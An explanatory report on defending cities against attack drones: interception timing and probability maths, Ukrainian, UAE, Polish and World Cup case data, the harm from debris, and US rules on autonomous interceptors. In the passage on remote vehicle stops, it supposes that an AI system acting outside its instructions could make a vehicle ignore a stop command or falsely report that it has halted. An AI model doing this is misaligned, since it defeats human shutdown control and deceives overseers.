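Suppose radar picks up a drone 10 kilometres away, about the range CBO gives for radar against small drones. The drone flies at 50 metres per second, roughly the speed of the propeller-driven Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed. It will arrive in 200 seconds.

The crew takes 60 seconds to identify the drone and decide what to do. In that time the drone covers 3 kilometres, leaving 7. The crew then launches an interceptor from the defended site that flies at 80 metres per second. The two aircraft approach each other at a combined 130 metres per second, so they meet after about 54 seconds, about 4.3 kilometres from the site.

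In general, if the drone flies at speed *v*, the interceptor at speed *u*, the detection distance is *D* and the decision takes time *t*, they meet at this distance from the site:

*u* × (*D* − *vt*) ÷ (*u* + *v*)

At these speeds, every extra ten seconds the crew spends deciding brings the meeting point about 300 metres closer. If the first interceptor misses and the crew immediately launches another, the second meets the drone about 2.7 kilometres out.

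A small quadcopter is slower, but the crew may not see it until it is much closer. If it is 2 kilometres away and flying at 20 metres per second, it arrives in 100 seconds. If the crew takes 60 seconds to decide, the quadcopter is 800 metres away, and the interceptor meets it 8 seconds later, 640 metres out. If the decision takes 90 seconds, they meet 2 seconds later, 160 metres out, which is hardly enough time to get the interceptor off the ground. After 60 seconds, the quadcopter would already be within range of a fixed jammer. A soldier with a net gun would have to wait until it was within 90 metres, a distance it covers in under five seconds.

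These calculations are optimistic for the defenders because they assume that the interceptor reaches full speed instantly and meets the drone head-on, and that the drone flies straight. Hills, buildings and slow data links all leave the crew with fewer seconds to respond, and the Task Force 401 handbook points out that planners rarely consider them together. Placing sensors further out and settling some decisions in advance would give the crew more time.

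The jet-powered Geran-5 flies at about 600 kilometres per hour and covers 10 kilometres in 60 seconds, so a crew that took a minute to decide would have no time left to intercept it. If the crew decided in 20 seconds, the same interceptor would meet the drone only about 2.2 kilometres out, and would be too slow to catch up if it missed.

### How many drones Ukraine stops

Ukraine's defences against propeller-driven drones were good and improving until jet-powered drones began arriving in large numbers in summer 2026. The figures in this table combine all effectors.

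| Period | Target | Stopped | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | All drones and missiles | 80.2% | Ukrainian defence ministry |
| March 2026 | All drones and missiles | 89.9% | Ukrainian defence ministry |
| September 2026 | Jet-powered drones | About 55% of 2,730 | Defense Express, a Ukrainian defence outlet |
| 1–10 November 2026 | Jet-powered drones | 83% (1,406 of 1,695) | Ukrainian General Staff |
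| 1–10 November 2026 | Other drones | 91% (1,662 of 1,824) | Ukrainian General Staff |
| 22–28 November 2026 | Jet-powered drones | 77% (871 of 1,126) | Ukrainian General Staff |
| 22–28 November 2026 | Other drones | 91% | Ukrainian General Staff |

The ministry's percentages come from Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026), and the September figure comes from UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"* (2026). The early November counts come from Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs in first ten days*, and the counts for the end of that month come from UNN.

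All these counts come from the Ukrainian side, and they differ somewhat. In late November Zelensky told the BBC that Ukraine was stopping about 70 per cent of jet-powered drones (UA.News, *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones*, 2026), a lower rate than his own General Staff's figures. He was also asking for more air-defence weapons at the time.

Decoys inflate the overall rates. Russia mixes cheap decoys among its attack drones, and every decoy that Ukraine stops counts as a success. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* estimated that hits that month equalled 17 per cent of all the drones Russia launched, but 28 per cent of the attack drones. The first figure fits the ministry's 80.2 per cent reasonably well, but the second is more useful to people living near a target.

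Most of the drones that get past Ukraine's defences are now jet-powered Shaheds. In the last full week of November, 255 of them got through, compared with roughly 70 other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). The jets made up nearly six in ten of the drones launched and almost eight in ten of those Ukraine failed to stop.

Most existing interceptor drones are too slow to chase a Geran-5, so engineers are trying to hit it from the front, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026). One prototype, SPYS, can sprint at 600 kilometres per hour, but this shortens its flying time. In 2025, Sternenko insisted that some interceptors could catch jet-powered Shaheds. A year later, when Russia was flying faster jet-powered drones, he said no effective interceptor was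 in mass production. Fighter aircraft have partly made up for the lack of interceptors, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*.

The improvement since September suggests that the defenders are catching up again, though the drop from 83 to 77 per cent within November makes this less certain. So far, the drones' speed explains the fall in Ukraine's success rate better than their autonomy does. Even if Knutov is right about the Geran-5's machine vision, an interceptor's main problem is still reaching the drone in time.

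### Ground robots, driverless cars and boats

Ground vehicles and boats are easier to deal with than aircraft because they don't fall on anyone when they stop. Police can block a driverless car with concrete bollards or a parked lorry, or puncture its tyres with a spike strip. Harbours can close their entrances with floating booms and nets. Soldiers can shoot at a robot's wheels or a boat's engine, as coastguards do with smugglers' speedboats, but warning shots are useful only if someone is watching through the machine's cameras. A boat full of explosives is best stopped a long way out.

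Some makers can also stop their vehicles remotely by sending a command over the mobile network. Software in the vehicle checks that the command is genuine and applies the brakes. This is the best method for a car that has only gone off course or cannot interpret its surroundings, because nobody has to damage anything or stand in its way. However, the method needs a working connection, and a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway can cause a crash.

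An intruder who has taken over the software that carries out a remote stop can make the vehicle ignore the command, or report that it has stopped while it keeps moving. An AI system acting outside its instructions could do the same if it controlled the computer that handles the command. An intruder in the manufacturer's network could misuse the stop command on many vehicles at once.

A safer design puts the stop on a separate circuit that cuts power to the motor without going through the main computer. Emergency buttons on factory robots often work this way. But somebody has to be close enough to press the button. If the maker adds a radio receiver so people can trigger the stop remotely, an attacker can jam that too.

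## When should many interceptors be sent up over a city?

Most effectors stop one machine at a time, but an attacker may send hundreds. On each of 15 nights in 2025, Russia launched more than 500 drones at Ukraine, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI*. Officers defending a city on such a night must decide how many interceptors to launch at each drone. Launching too few lets more drones reach their targets, but launching many puts more metal above people's homes, and nearly all of it falls to the ground.

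### How many drones get through

A leaker is an attacking craft that gets past all the interceptors sent against it. Suppose each interceptor destroys its target with probability *p*, so it misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the crew sends *n* interceptors at one drone, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, they all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *N* drones, the expected number of leakers is:

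*N* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 100 drones attack and *p* is 0.7, on average 30 get through when one interceptor is sent at each drone, 9 when two are sent and about 3 when three are sent. That *p* is slightly better than the "over 60 per cent" that the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine claims for its interceptor missions. On average, the first hundred interceptors stop 70 drones, the second hundred stop 21 and the third hundred only about 6. Even with three interceptors for each drone, the chance that no drone gets through is only about 6 per cent.

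Launching three interceptors at once is wasteful, because one was enough for 70 of the 100 drones. A crew with enough time can launch one and send another only if the drone is still flying.

| Method, for 100 drones and *p* = 0.7 | Interceptors used | Expected leakers |
|---|---|---|
| One at each drone | 100 | 30 |
| Two at once | 200 | 9 |
| Three at once | 300 | 2.7 |
| One, then one at each survivor, then one more | About 139 | 2.7 |
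| One, then two at once at each survivor | About 160 | 2.7 |

The total of 139 interceptors is 100 in the first round, 30 in the second and 9 in the third. A crew with time for only two rounds should launch one interceptor at each drone first and then two at each survivor, because fewer drones will be left by then. Reversing the order would take about 209 interceptors for the same result.

A crew has barely enough time for three rounds against a propeller-driven drone. In the earlier timing example, the second interceptor met the drone 2.7 kilometres out, and a third would meet it at about 1.6 kilometres if the crew noticed each miss at once. Against a jet-powered Geran-5, even a crew that decided in 20 seconds would make its second attempt about 700 metres from the site, less than nine seconds after the first.

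Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reported that faster Russian drones can also cut gun crews' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. A defence against jet-powered drones therefore has to launch several interceptors at once or let more drones through, and it uses up its interceptors about twice as fast.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

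Real attacks don't quite fit any of the formula's three assumptions, which are that every target is worth hitting, that every interceptor has the same chance of hitting, and that one miss doesn't make the next more likely.

The first assumption fails when some of the drones are decoys. Russia launched 5,131 drones in December 2025, and the Institute for Science and International Security classed only 3,065 of them as strike drones, so about 40% were decoys. Suppose defenders have 200 interceptors for 100 drones with the same proportion of decoys. If they cannot tell which drones are armed, they send two interceptors at each, and about five armed drones get through. If they could recognise and ignore the decoys, they could send three or four at each armed drone, and only about one would get through.

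Some targets are also harder to hit than others. Suppose half of 100 drones are propeller-driven and easy to hit (*p* = 0.9) and half are jets (*p* = 0.5). The average is still 0.7, but firing three interceptors at each drone lets about 6 through, nearly all of them jets, instead of the 3 expected if every drone had *p* = 0.7. Firing two at each propeller drone and four at each jet uses the same 300 interceptors and lets between 3 and 4 through on average.

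The calculation is most wrong when interceptors fail together. Suppose bad weather grounds every interceptor on one night in ten, and each interceptor succeeds 78 per cent of the time on the other nine. The overall success rate is still 70 per cent, but three interceptors for each drone now let through an average of 11 drones a night, because all 100 get through on the bad night. A gun or missile that works in bad weather would help much more than a fourth interceptor for each drone, which would barely lower the average.

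Bad weather can stop many interceptors at once, as it has in Ukraine. *Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense* reports that Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wrote on 12 February 2026 that interceptor drones, helicopters and aircraft took part in the defence in favourable weather. Interceptor drones made a large share of the kills around Kyiv that month, but probably mostly on clear nights, so that share is little evidence of how they perform in bad weather. Electronic interference can also stop several interceptors at once. Some Shaheds carry jammers, as The Independent noted, and a jammer that cuts one interceptor's video link will probably cut the next one's.

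### When a shot does more harm than good

Shooting down a drone can be more dangerous for the people underneath than letting it through. Let *L* be the expected harm if the drone gets through, *D* the harm from debris after a hit, and *M* the harm from an interceptor that misses and falls. Harm can be measured in deaths, injuries or money, as long as all three use the same unit.

If the crew holds fire, the expected harm is *L*. If it launches one interceptor, there are two possible outcomes. With probability *p* the interceptor hits, and the harm is *D*. With probability 1 − *p* it misses, the drone gets through anyway, and the harm is *L* + *M*. So firing is better when:

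*L* > *pD* + (1 − *p*)(*L* + *M*)

Subtracting (1 − *p*)*L* from both sides leaves *pL* > *pD* + (1 − *p*)*M*, and dividing by *p* gives the rule:

*L* > *D* + *M*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

The harm from a miss counts for less than half its full value at *p* = 0.7, but for nine times its full value at *p* = 0.1, which is why firing the 208 unguided rockets over Palmdale was such a poor choice.

Figures from Ukraine suggest the size of *L*. In May 2026 long-range missiles and drones killed 115 civilians there and injured 803, according to *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026). *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII* (Welsch, 2026) counts 634 drones that got through that month. Even if drones caused all the deaths, that would be fewer than 0.2 deaths for each drone that got through. But this average includes drones that hit empty ground, and a drone heading for a block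 of flats is more dangerous.

Suppose an armed drone approaching a residential district would kill 0.5 people on average. Debris from a drone that is shot down would kill 0.05, since its warhead may survive, and a falling interceptor would kill 0.01. These numbers are invented, and the two for falling objects are deliberately high. The right-hand side of the rule comes to about 0.054, far below 0.5, so the crew should fire. Firing cuts the expected deaths from 0.5 to about 0.19.

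Suppose a small unarmed drone has lost its link over the same district. If it is left alone, it may land safely or fall on someone, and the expected number of deaths, *L*, is 0.01. If an interceptor rams it, both aircraft will fall, so *D* is about 0.02. Since *D* is larger than *L*, even an interceptor that is certain to hit would raise the expected number of deaths. The crew should leave the drone alone, follow it and warn people, unless it can catch the drone in a net or bring it down over a river or an empty field.

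A crew often doesn't know whether a drone is armed. With the same numbers, one shot is justified once the chance that it is armed exceeds about 3 per cent. That threshold is easy to meet in a city at war, where most drones overhead are attacking, but hard to meet at a football match, where nearly all of them belong to hobbyists.

The same rule limits how many interceptors a crew should launch together. A second interceptor helps only if the first misses, and a third helps only if the first two miss. Any interceptor that isn't needed still falls, just as one that misses does. A crew can test each extra interceptor by replacing *p* in the rule with the chance that the earlier ones miss and it hits.

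| Interceptor launched at the same time | Chance that it makes the difference | Worth launching if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.05 |
| Second | 21% | 0.09 |
| Third | 6% | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 2% | 0.57 |

For an armed drone with *L* = 0.5, the third interceptor is still worth launching, but the fourth does more harm than good. The limit depends heavily on *M*. If falling interceptors did a tenth as much harm, a fifth interceptor would be justified. An interceptor that can fly home when it has no target adds almost no risk. Ukraine put one such model, the Alexa Spatium, into service in August, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). A missile with a live warhead adds far more risk. If *M* were 0.2, a crew should still fire one missile at the armed drone, but not two together.

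### The house at Wyryki

The best-documented case of a missed shot hitting a home comes from eastern Poland. Around 20 Russian drones crossed the border on the night of 9–10 September 2025, and Polish and other NATO aircraft went up to stop them. Officials first said a drone had hit a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola, but about a week later a minister said it was probably a missile from a Polish aircraft, according to Reuters' *Polish missile likely hit house during Russian drone incursion, says minister* (2025).

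Prosecutors established that the missile that hit the house was an AIM-9X from an F-35 and that its warhead exploded, although early press reports had described an unexploded missile from an F-16. The blast damaged neighbouring buildings and two cars but injured nobody, according to hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026). The prosecutors found that the operational commander and the pilots had acted lawfully, and called the damage an "unavoidable collateral consequence" of a rapid response.

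Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighter jet missile, not drone, destroyed house roof during Russian incursion* (2025) reported that the house was the only thing damaged in the incursion. More than a dozen drones fell on Polish territory, only some of them after being intercepted. The defence therefore did more damage on the ground than the drones did. The commander may still have been right to fire, because nobody knew that night what the drones carried, and the stray drone that hit Zagreb in 2022 had a bomb on board. A crew can avoid some of this damage if it can choose when to fire or use a smaller weapon.

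### Debris over the Gulf cities

The war with Iran produced far more interceptions over cities, and most of the published numbers come from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Iran began retaliating after the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026. By 3 March the UAE's defence ministry had detected 812 drones, 186 ballistic missiles and eight cruise missiles, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026). Aletihad put the count later in March at 1,475 drones, of which the defences intercepted 1,385 (94 per cent) and 90 fell inside the country. There seems to be no independent count of the interceptions.

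Interceptions can drop debris on a city even when they stop nearly every drone. On 7 March the ministry claimed to have intercepted 119 of 121 drones, and the same day debris from an interception struck a tower in Dubai Marina without injuring anyone, according to Menon in *Iran conflict*.

Official accounts conflict over what caused the casualties. On the first day, the state news agency, WAM (2026), reported that missile debris had killed a civilian in a residential area. *UAE intercepts 165 ballistic missiles, 541 drones* reports that a ministry statement a few days later attributed the first three deaths and 58 injuries to drones that had fallen in the country, and only material damage to debris. Soon afterwards, the ministry's spokesman said that all the damage came from debris and none from direct strikes, according to Samaa TV's *UAE says 161 of 174 Iranian ballistic missiles destroyed*.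 A government has an interest in blaming debris, because debris suggests that the interception succeeded.

Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian harm in wars, lists individual incidents, although it relies partly on the same official statements. Drone debris injured at least two people at two houses in Dubai on 1 March. Missile debris killed two people and injured three in Abu Dhabi on 26 March, and another 12 were injured there on 3 April. Including the death on the first day, debris killed at least three people.

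The UAE's civilian death toll stood at ten by the time the country had reported intercepting about 2,700 drones and missiles, according to Gulf Daily News. Three deaths in 2,700 interceptions is about one for every 900. Even if debris had caused all six deaths in the March count, that would be about one for every 270. Both rates are well below the 0.05 in the worked example, but many of the interceptions must have taken place over sea or desert, and the rate over a crowded district would be higher. The death toll also leaves out the 217 injuries.

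The United States sent 10,000 Merops interceptor drones to the region within five days of the start of the war, according to Kurdistan24. At three interceptors for each attacking drone, that would be enough for about 3,300 drones, more than the 2,191 that the UAE had reported intercepting. But the US Army secretary, who gave the 10,000 figure, was counting deliveries and gave no number for launches, hits or misses, so the figure is not evidence that interceptor drones worked over Gulf cities.

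Debris can also fall on the same people repeatedly. After defenders intercepted more than 20 drones above Erbil, in northern Iraq, one homeowner with a hole in his living-room ceiling said it was the third or fourth time his house had been damaged, according to Kurdistan24's *Drone Debris Strikes Homes in Erbil After Nighttime Interceptions*. Nobody was hurt, but if interceptions usually happen in the same place, the people living below bear much of the risk of protecting everyone else.

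### Kyiv

Kyiv has been defending itself with large numbers of interceptors for longer than any other city. The most useful outside source is the Ukraine Air War Monitor, a newsletter by the analyst Marcus Welsch, which the Kyiv Dialogue publishes with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. Welsch relies partly on the Ukrainian Air Force's data, so the newsletter isn't fully independent, but he adds his own records of what the drones hit.

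In the Monitor's figures, Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones fell from 98 per cent in February 2025 to 80 per cent in October. It recovered to 87 per cent in February 2026, when 658 drones still got through (Konrad Adenauer Foundation, 2026), and to 91.5 per cent in May. The Kyiv Independent put the peak slightly higher, at about 95 per cent. Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones in May, so at that rate about 375 would have got through, far fewer than the 634 that Welsch counted.

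Ukraine stopped between 93 and 96 per cent of the drones in the big attacks aimed mainly at Kyiv on 15 June and on 2 and 6 July, compared with a nationwide average of 90.1 per cent in June. If each interception attempt works 60 per cent of the time, three attempts at each drone would stop about 94 per cent, so these results are roughly what a dense, layered defence should achieve. Welsch also finds that Ukraine does better against intense attacks than against smaller ones spread over many regions. Decoys may explain part of this, if Russia uses more of them in its largest waves.

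Stopping the drones did not make those nights safe, because ballistic missiles still got through. The attack of 2 July killed 30 people in Kyiv. Ukraine intercepted only 17 per cent of the ballistic missiles that night and none on 6 July, which Welsch attributes to a shortage of interceptor missiles. More interceptor drones would not have helped, because they are far too slow to catch a ballistic missile. The Kyiv Dialogue adds that the total explosive power that got through more than doubled in July, although Russia launched fewer drones than in June. The number of leakers does not measure this total, because warheads differ in size.

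Russia then began sending jet-powered drones in large numbers. Ukraine shot down 88 per cent of all drones on 27 August and 79 per cent on 31 August, according to Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026). Russia also began sending the jet-powered drones three or four at a time, sometimes ten, about every half hour instead of in one huge wave at night.

ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026), an Associated Press report, follows a machine-gun crew outside Kyiv one night. A drone appears as a red marker moving across the commander's tablet, but it is out of reach before anyone can fire. An explosion follows a few kilometres away. Officials said the drone caused it, while witnesses thought it was a Ukrainian air-defence rocket.

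That uncertainty affects nearly every report of debris in the city. On 18 November falling debris injured three people in Kyiv, and the mayor said some of it had hit the 11th floor of a 28-storey block, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia attacks Kyiv with drones, injures 3, hits 28-story residential building*. The city administration checked and said the block had not been hit, according to UA.News' *The Kyiv City State Administration has denied reports that drone debris struck* (2026). On 23 November debris set fire to a building in the centre and injured five people, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Falling drone debris sparks fire in central Kyiv* (2026). On 2 December debris injured two people in a nine-storey block, a day after a combined attack on the city killed five, according to UA.News' *In Kyiv's Svyatoshynsky District, debris from a Russian drone struck a nine-story*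 (2026).

Kyiv's experience suggests that debris regularly injures people and starts fires but kills far fewer people than the attacks do. The size of the difference is unknown because nobody seems to publish casualties from debris separately from those of direct hits. The Air Force does list the locations of hits and debris separately. According to Fakti.bg's *Kyiv under attack*, it reported 81 of 96 drones stopped on the night of 13–14 November, with hits at eight locations and debris at two.

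### The World Cup

The 2026 World Cup was nearly the opposite case, with a packed crowd below and very little reason to think that any particular drone was armed. The United States had to protect 78 matches in 11 cities. Federal agencies detected almost 1,600 drones in restricted airspace and seized more than 700, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Victory* (2026). Most pilots were careless rather than hostile, and The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026) described the high-risk flights as "a small slice of the total".

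CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026) explains that destroying a drone over a stadium may drop debris on the crowd, and that jamming may disturb the many friendly signals nearby. The only publicly known physical interceptor was therefore a drone that fires a tethered net and tows its catch away. Other equipment took over an intruding drone's control link and landed it at a chosen spot. The Department of War says the Pentagon's share of the money likewise went to sensors and to equipment that stops drones without hitting them.

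The FBI's director said that his agency and its partners "took down over 700 drones" at the World Cup, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). The announcement also says that they "seized" the drones, which could mean taking them from pilots on the ground. At earlier events, the FBI used technical means against only about 175 of more than 1,400 illegal drones, according to Autonomy Global's *FIFA's World Cup Will Be America's Biggest Counter‑UAS Stress Test*. Officers on the ground probably ended many of the World Cup flights too.

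The tournament shows that police and federal teams can deal with hundreds of hobbyists without dropping anything on a crowd. It did not test them against an armed drone without a control link, let alone dozens at once.

| Place | Official figures | Outside evidence | Known harm from the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, September 2025 | About 20 drones crossed the border | Press reports blamed a missile before prosecutors confirmed it | Several buildings and two cars damaged; no injuries |
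| UAE, March 2026 | 1,385 of 1,475 drones intercepted | Airwars' list of incidents; no outside count of interceptions | At least three deaths from debris |
| Ukraine, mainly Kyiv, summer 2026 | 88% of drones stopped on 27 August, 79% on 31 August | Welsch's 93–96% for the big attacks of June and July, partly from official data | Fires and injuries from debris; no separate total |
| World Cup, June–July 2026 | More than 700 of almost 1,600 drones seized | CSIS and trade press found mostly hobbyists | None reported |

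### The commander's decisions

It is best to stop an armed drone before it reaches the built-up area. This reduces *D* and *M* without lowering the chance of a hit, and it leaves time for a second attempt. The crews therefore need to be at or beyond the city's edge. At the speeds used earlier, a crew at the edge could make all three attempts at a propeller drone while it is still over land outside the city.

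Wreckage also keeps moving forward as it falls. A drone hit at 2,000 metres takes about 20 seconds to reach the ground. Without air resistance, the pieces of a propeller drone would travel about a kilometre in that time, and those of a jet-powered Geran-5 more than three. Air resistance shortens both distances, but a jet drone hit two kilometres outside the city could still come down in the suburbs. Homes outside a city can also be hit, as the house at Wyryki was.

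Ukraine tries to steer attacking drones into narrow corridors, using electronic warfare and AI, so that interceptors have a better chance of hitting them. Routing those corridors over rivers, forests and industrial land would also reduce the harm from debris. This isn't possible at a stadium, where the drone is already over the crowd by the time anyone can reach it.

The same rule guides the choice of effector. When a drone is probably harmless, a net or a takeover of the control link is best, because *D* is close to zero. When hundreds of armed drones are coming, handling them one by one lets too many through, and a commander should accept some debris in return for a higher *p*. A fighter's missile makes sense over open country, but over houses it is a last choice against anything smaller than a cruise missile or a large attack drone.

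Closing the airspace removes airliners and hobbyists, and makes any drone still flying more suspicious. For the World Cup, the aviation authority imposed nearly 250 temporary restrictions. The zones reached three and a half miles from each stadium and up to 3,000 feet, with smaller rings of one mile around the fan festivals. Officials estimated that they had about 90 seconds to decide what to do after detecting a drone. A drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses the one-mile ring in 80 seconds, so the fan festival zones gave crews little time, though they helped with prosecuting pilots and keeping honest ones away. Closures also have drawbacks, such as the diversion of medical flights in El Paso.

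Some friendly aircraft, including police helicopters, fighters and the interceptors themselves, keep flying even when the airspace is closed. Launching three interceptors at each of 100 drones puts 300 more objects on the radar screens, and a crew may mistake one for an attacker. The safest solution is to give every crew the same map of everything in the air. "We're not there yet," the head of Task Force 401 said in the War Department's *Joint Interagency Task Force Integrates Skills, Creates Layered Counter-Drone Defense* (2025). Homeland Security also warned before the World Cup that uncoordinated counter-drone systems could interfere with each other and leave gaps.

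A warning to the public reduces every term in the rule. A roof protects people much better from small fragments than from a warhead, so sheltering cuts *D* and *M* by more than *L* and strengthens the case for firing. Even if a warning halved *L*, *D* and *M* equally, the decision to fire would stay the same, but half as many people would be hurt. Dubai told people to stay indoors until the all-clear and not to film, according to Pavithran, in *Dubai building hit by debris from interception, no injuries reported*. It told those already on the road to keep driving and take shelter when they arrived.

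Warnings become less effective if they come too often. On 27 August Kyiv had 13 air-raid alerts lasting 15 hours in total, and shops closed several times a day. People can't spend 15 hours in a shelter every day, and those who stop going lose its protection. At a stadium, a warning would come too late, because tens of thousands of people can't get under cover in 90 seconds.

Finally, the commander has to keep enough interceptors for the next wave. Suppose a city has 300 interceptors and faces two waves of 100 drones before it can restock, again with *p* = 0.7. Launching three at once at every drone in the first wave lets about 3 drones through but leaves no interceptors for the second wave, so all 100 of its drones get through. Splitting the stock evenly between the waves and launching each half at once lets about 20 through each time. Launching one interceptor at each drone, then firing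 up to two more times at any that survive, uses about 139 interceptors per wave and lets about 3 drones through each time.

Defenders mostly can't economise that way against jets. In late August an unnamed Ukrainian official said the country had only a few hundred drones able to catch the newest Gerans, and needed thousands. Three or four jets every half hour for 15 hours would total about 90 to 120. At three interceptors per jet, that would use up 270 to 360 in a day, which may be the whole stock. Small, frequent batches therefore suit an attacker who wants to exhaust the defence, and a commander may have to leave some targets undefended to save interceptors for a hospital or power station later in the day.

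### For and against a dense defence

The case for sending up many interceptors is strongest in a city under repeated armed attack. Far fewer drones get through when defenders make a second and third attempt to stop them, and no single countermeasure in service is reliable enough to make those extra attempts unnecessary. Ukraine stopped a larger share of drones in the big attacks on heavily defended Kyiv than across the country as a whole. The UAE's rough figures suggest that a typical interception kills very few people. Using cheap interceptors against drones also saves scarce Patriot missiles for use against ballistic missiles.

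There are also good arguments against sending up many interceptors. Identical interceptors share the same weaknesses, so a city can buy thousands and still be defenceless in an ice storm. Each extra interceptor adds less benefit than the last, while the risk from falling ones grows in proportion to their number. If the interceptors are too slow to catch jets, launching more of them only adds to what falls. A crowded sky also makes it easier to hit a friendly aircraft by mistake. A commander with a visible stock of interceptors may be tempted to use them on a stray drone that would have done less harm if left alone.

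On balance, a dense defence is right for Kyiv and was probably right for the Gulf cities, provided that most of it is outside the built-up area and its crews have more than one way to stop a drone. An inner ring is still worthwhile around power stations and other places where a single drone getting through would do exceptional damage, with limits on how many interceptors its crews may launch at once. A city at peace needs a much smaller defence. Against most unauthorised drones, a few nets, a way to take over the control link and officers who can find the pilot would do less harm than a swarm of interceptors, but they would leave the city with very little defence against a real attack.

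## Should interceptors be allowed to fire without a human decision?

Making up to three attempts at each drone requires many decisions to fire, and a crew may not have time for them all. A crew that took a minute to decide about a jet-powered Geran-5 would lose its chance to hit it. Anti-ship missiles leave even less time. One flying at 300 metres per second covers the last mile to a ship in under six seconds.

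Suppose instead that 100 slow, propeller-driven drones reach a city within five minutes, and an officer needs ten seconds to check a target and approve a shot. One officer can approve 30 shots in that time. If the city launches one interceptor at a time, up to three per drone, it needs about 139 shots and therefore five officers. A city that faces only slow drones can hire more officers before it hands the decision to software. Extra officers wouldn't help the ship, because one person's reaction time could use up most of the six seconds.

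The enemy can also jam the radio link between an interceptor and its pilot. If the link fails in the last few hundred metres, an interceptor that can't steer itself will probably miss. That is a good reason to let software steer the interceptor to a target a person has chosen, but a much weaker reason to let software choose the target.

### Who decides, and when

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves each target before the weapon attacks it. Academics call this having a human "in the loop", and Just Security roughly equates it with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. With a human "on the loop", the weapon picks its own targets while a person supervises, and the person steps in only to stop it. If no one supervises the weapon, the last human decision is to switch it on.

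| Arrangement | What the person does | Example | If the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | Picks or confirms the target | Anvil, the ramming drone in Northern Command's kit | The weapon finishes the approved attack or breaks off |
| Supervision | Watches, and can stop the weapon | The Phalanx ship's gun in automatic mode | The person can't stop a weapon that depends on the link; a wired one is unaffected |
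| No supervision | Switches the weapon on | Reportedly the Russian V2U | Nothing changes |

Current AI-guided interceptors mostly seem to belong in the first row. Anduril says Anvil flies itself towards a target and sends back video so that an operator can confirm the target before the collision. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the Merops interceptor can use AI to navigate when jamming cuts its radio and satellite signals. In both cases the software does the flying, which is hard for a human pilot at high speed, and the crew decides what to attack. Makers publish little about how often their tracking software confuses a drone with a bird or a helicopter.

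Ukraine divided the work similarly in its June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases. Each drone could correct its course after losing its radio link, but operators picked the targets on their screens, according to Just Security.

### What American policy permits

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), bans none of the three arrangements. A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and further approval before the armed forces can use it. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

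Operator-supervised weapons can skip the senior reviews if they are for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which are too fast or too large for normal procedures. They may select only equipment ("materiel") as targets. They may defend bases, vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on them, and a weapon defending a base doesn't have to be located there. They still need testing and a legal review, and operators must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

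In 2012, the Department of Defense limited this exemption to crewed platforms and staffed installations. In 2023, it extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The analyst Zak Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change would make it easier to develop an armed robot. The extension is harder to justify than the original exemption, because a slow decision about defending an empty boat risks money rather than lives.

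If the enemy jams the radio link an interceptor depends on, nobody can stop the interceptor, so it arguably no longer qualifies for the exemption for operator-supervised weapons. An interceptor that pursues only a target picked by a person is semi-autonomous and doesn't need senior review even without that exemption. The person may pick a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general type. An order to attack one formation of Shaheds would therefore count as a human selection, but an order to attack any Shahed would not.

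The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires a yearly review of the directive, as well as the update that was due in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published that update, though it may have approved one without announcing it. It revised its targeting doctrine unannounced in April, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. According to the new doctrine, the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". For automatic air defence, this is true only if switching the system on counts as the critical decision.

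Congress may write some of these rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require that people be able to supervise, stop and manually control the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The weapons would have to record how they selected their targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. But the office that would oversee testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

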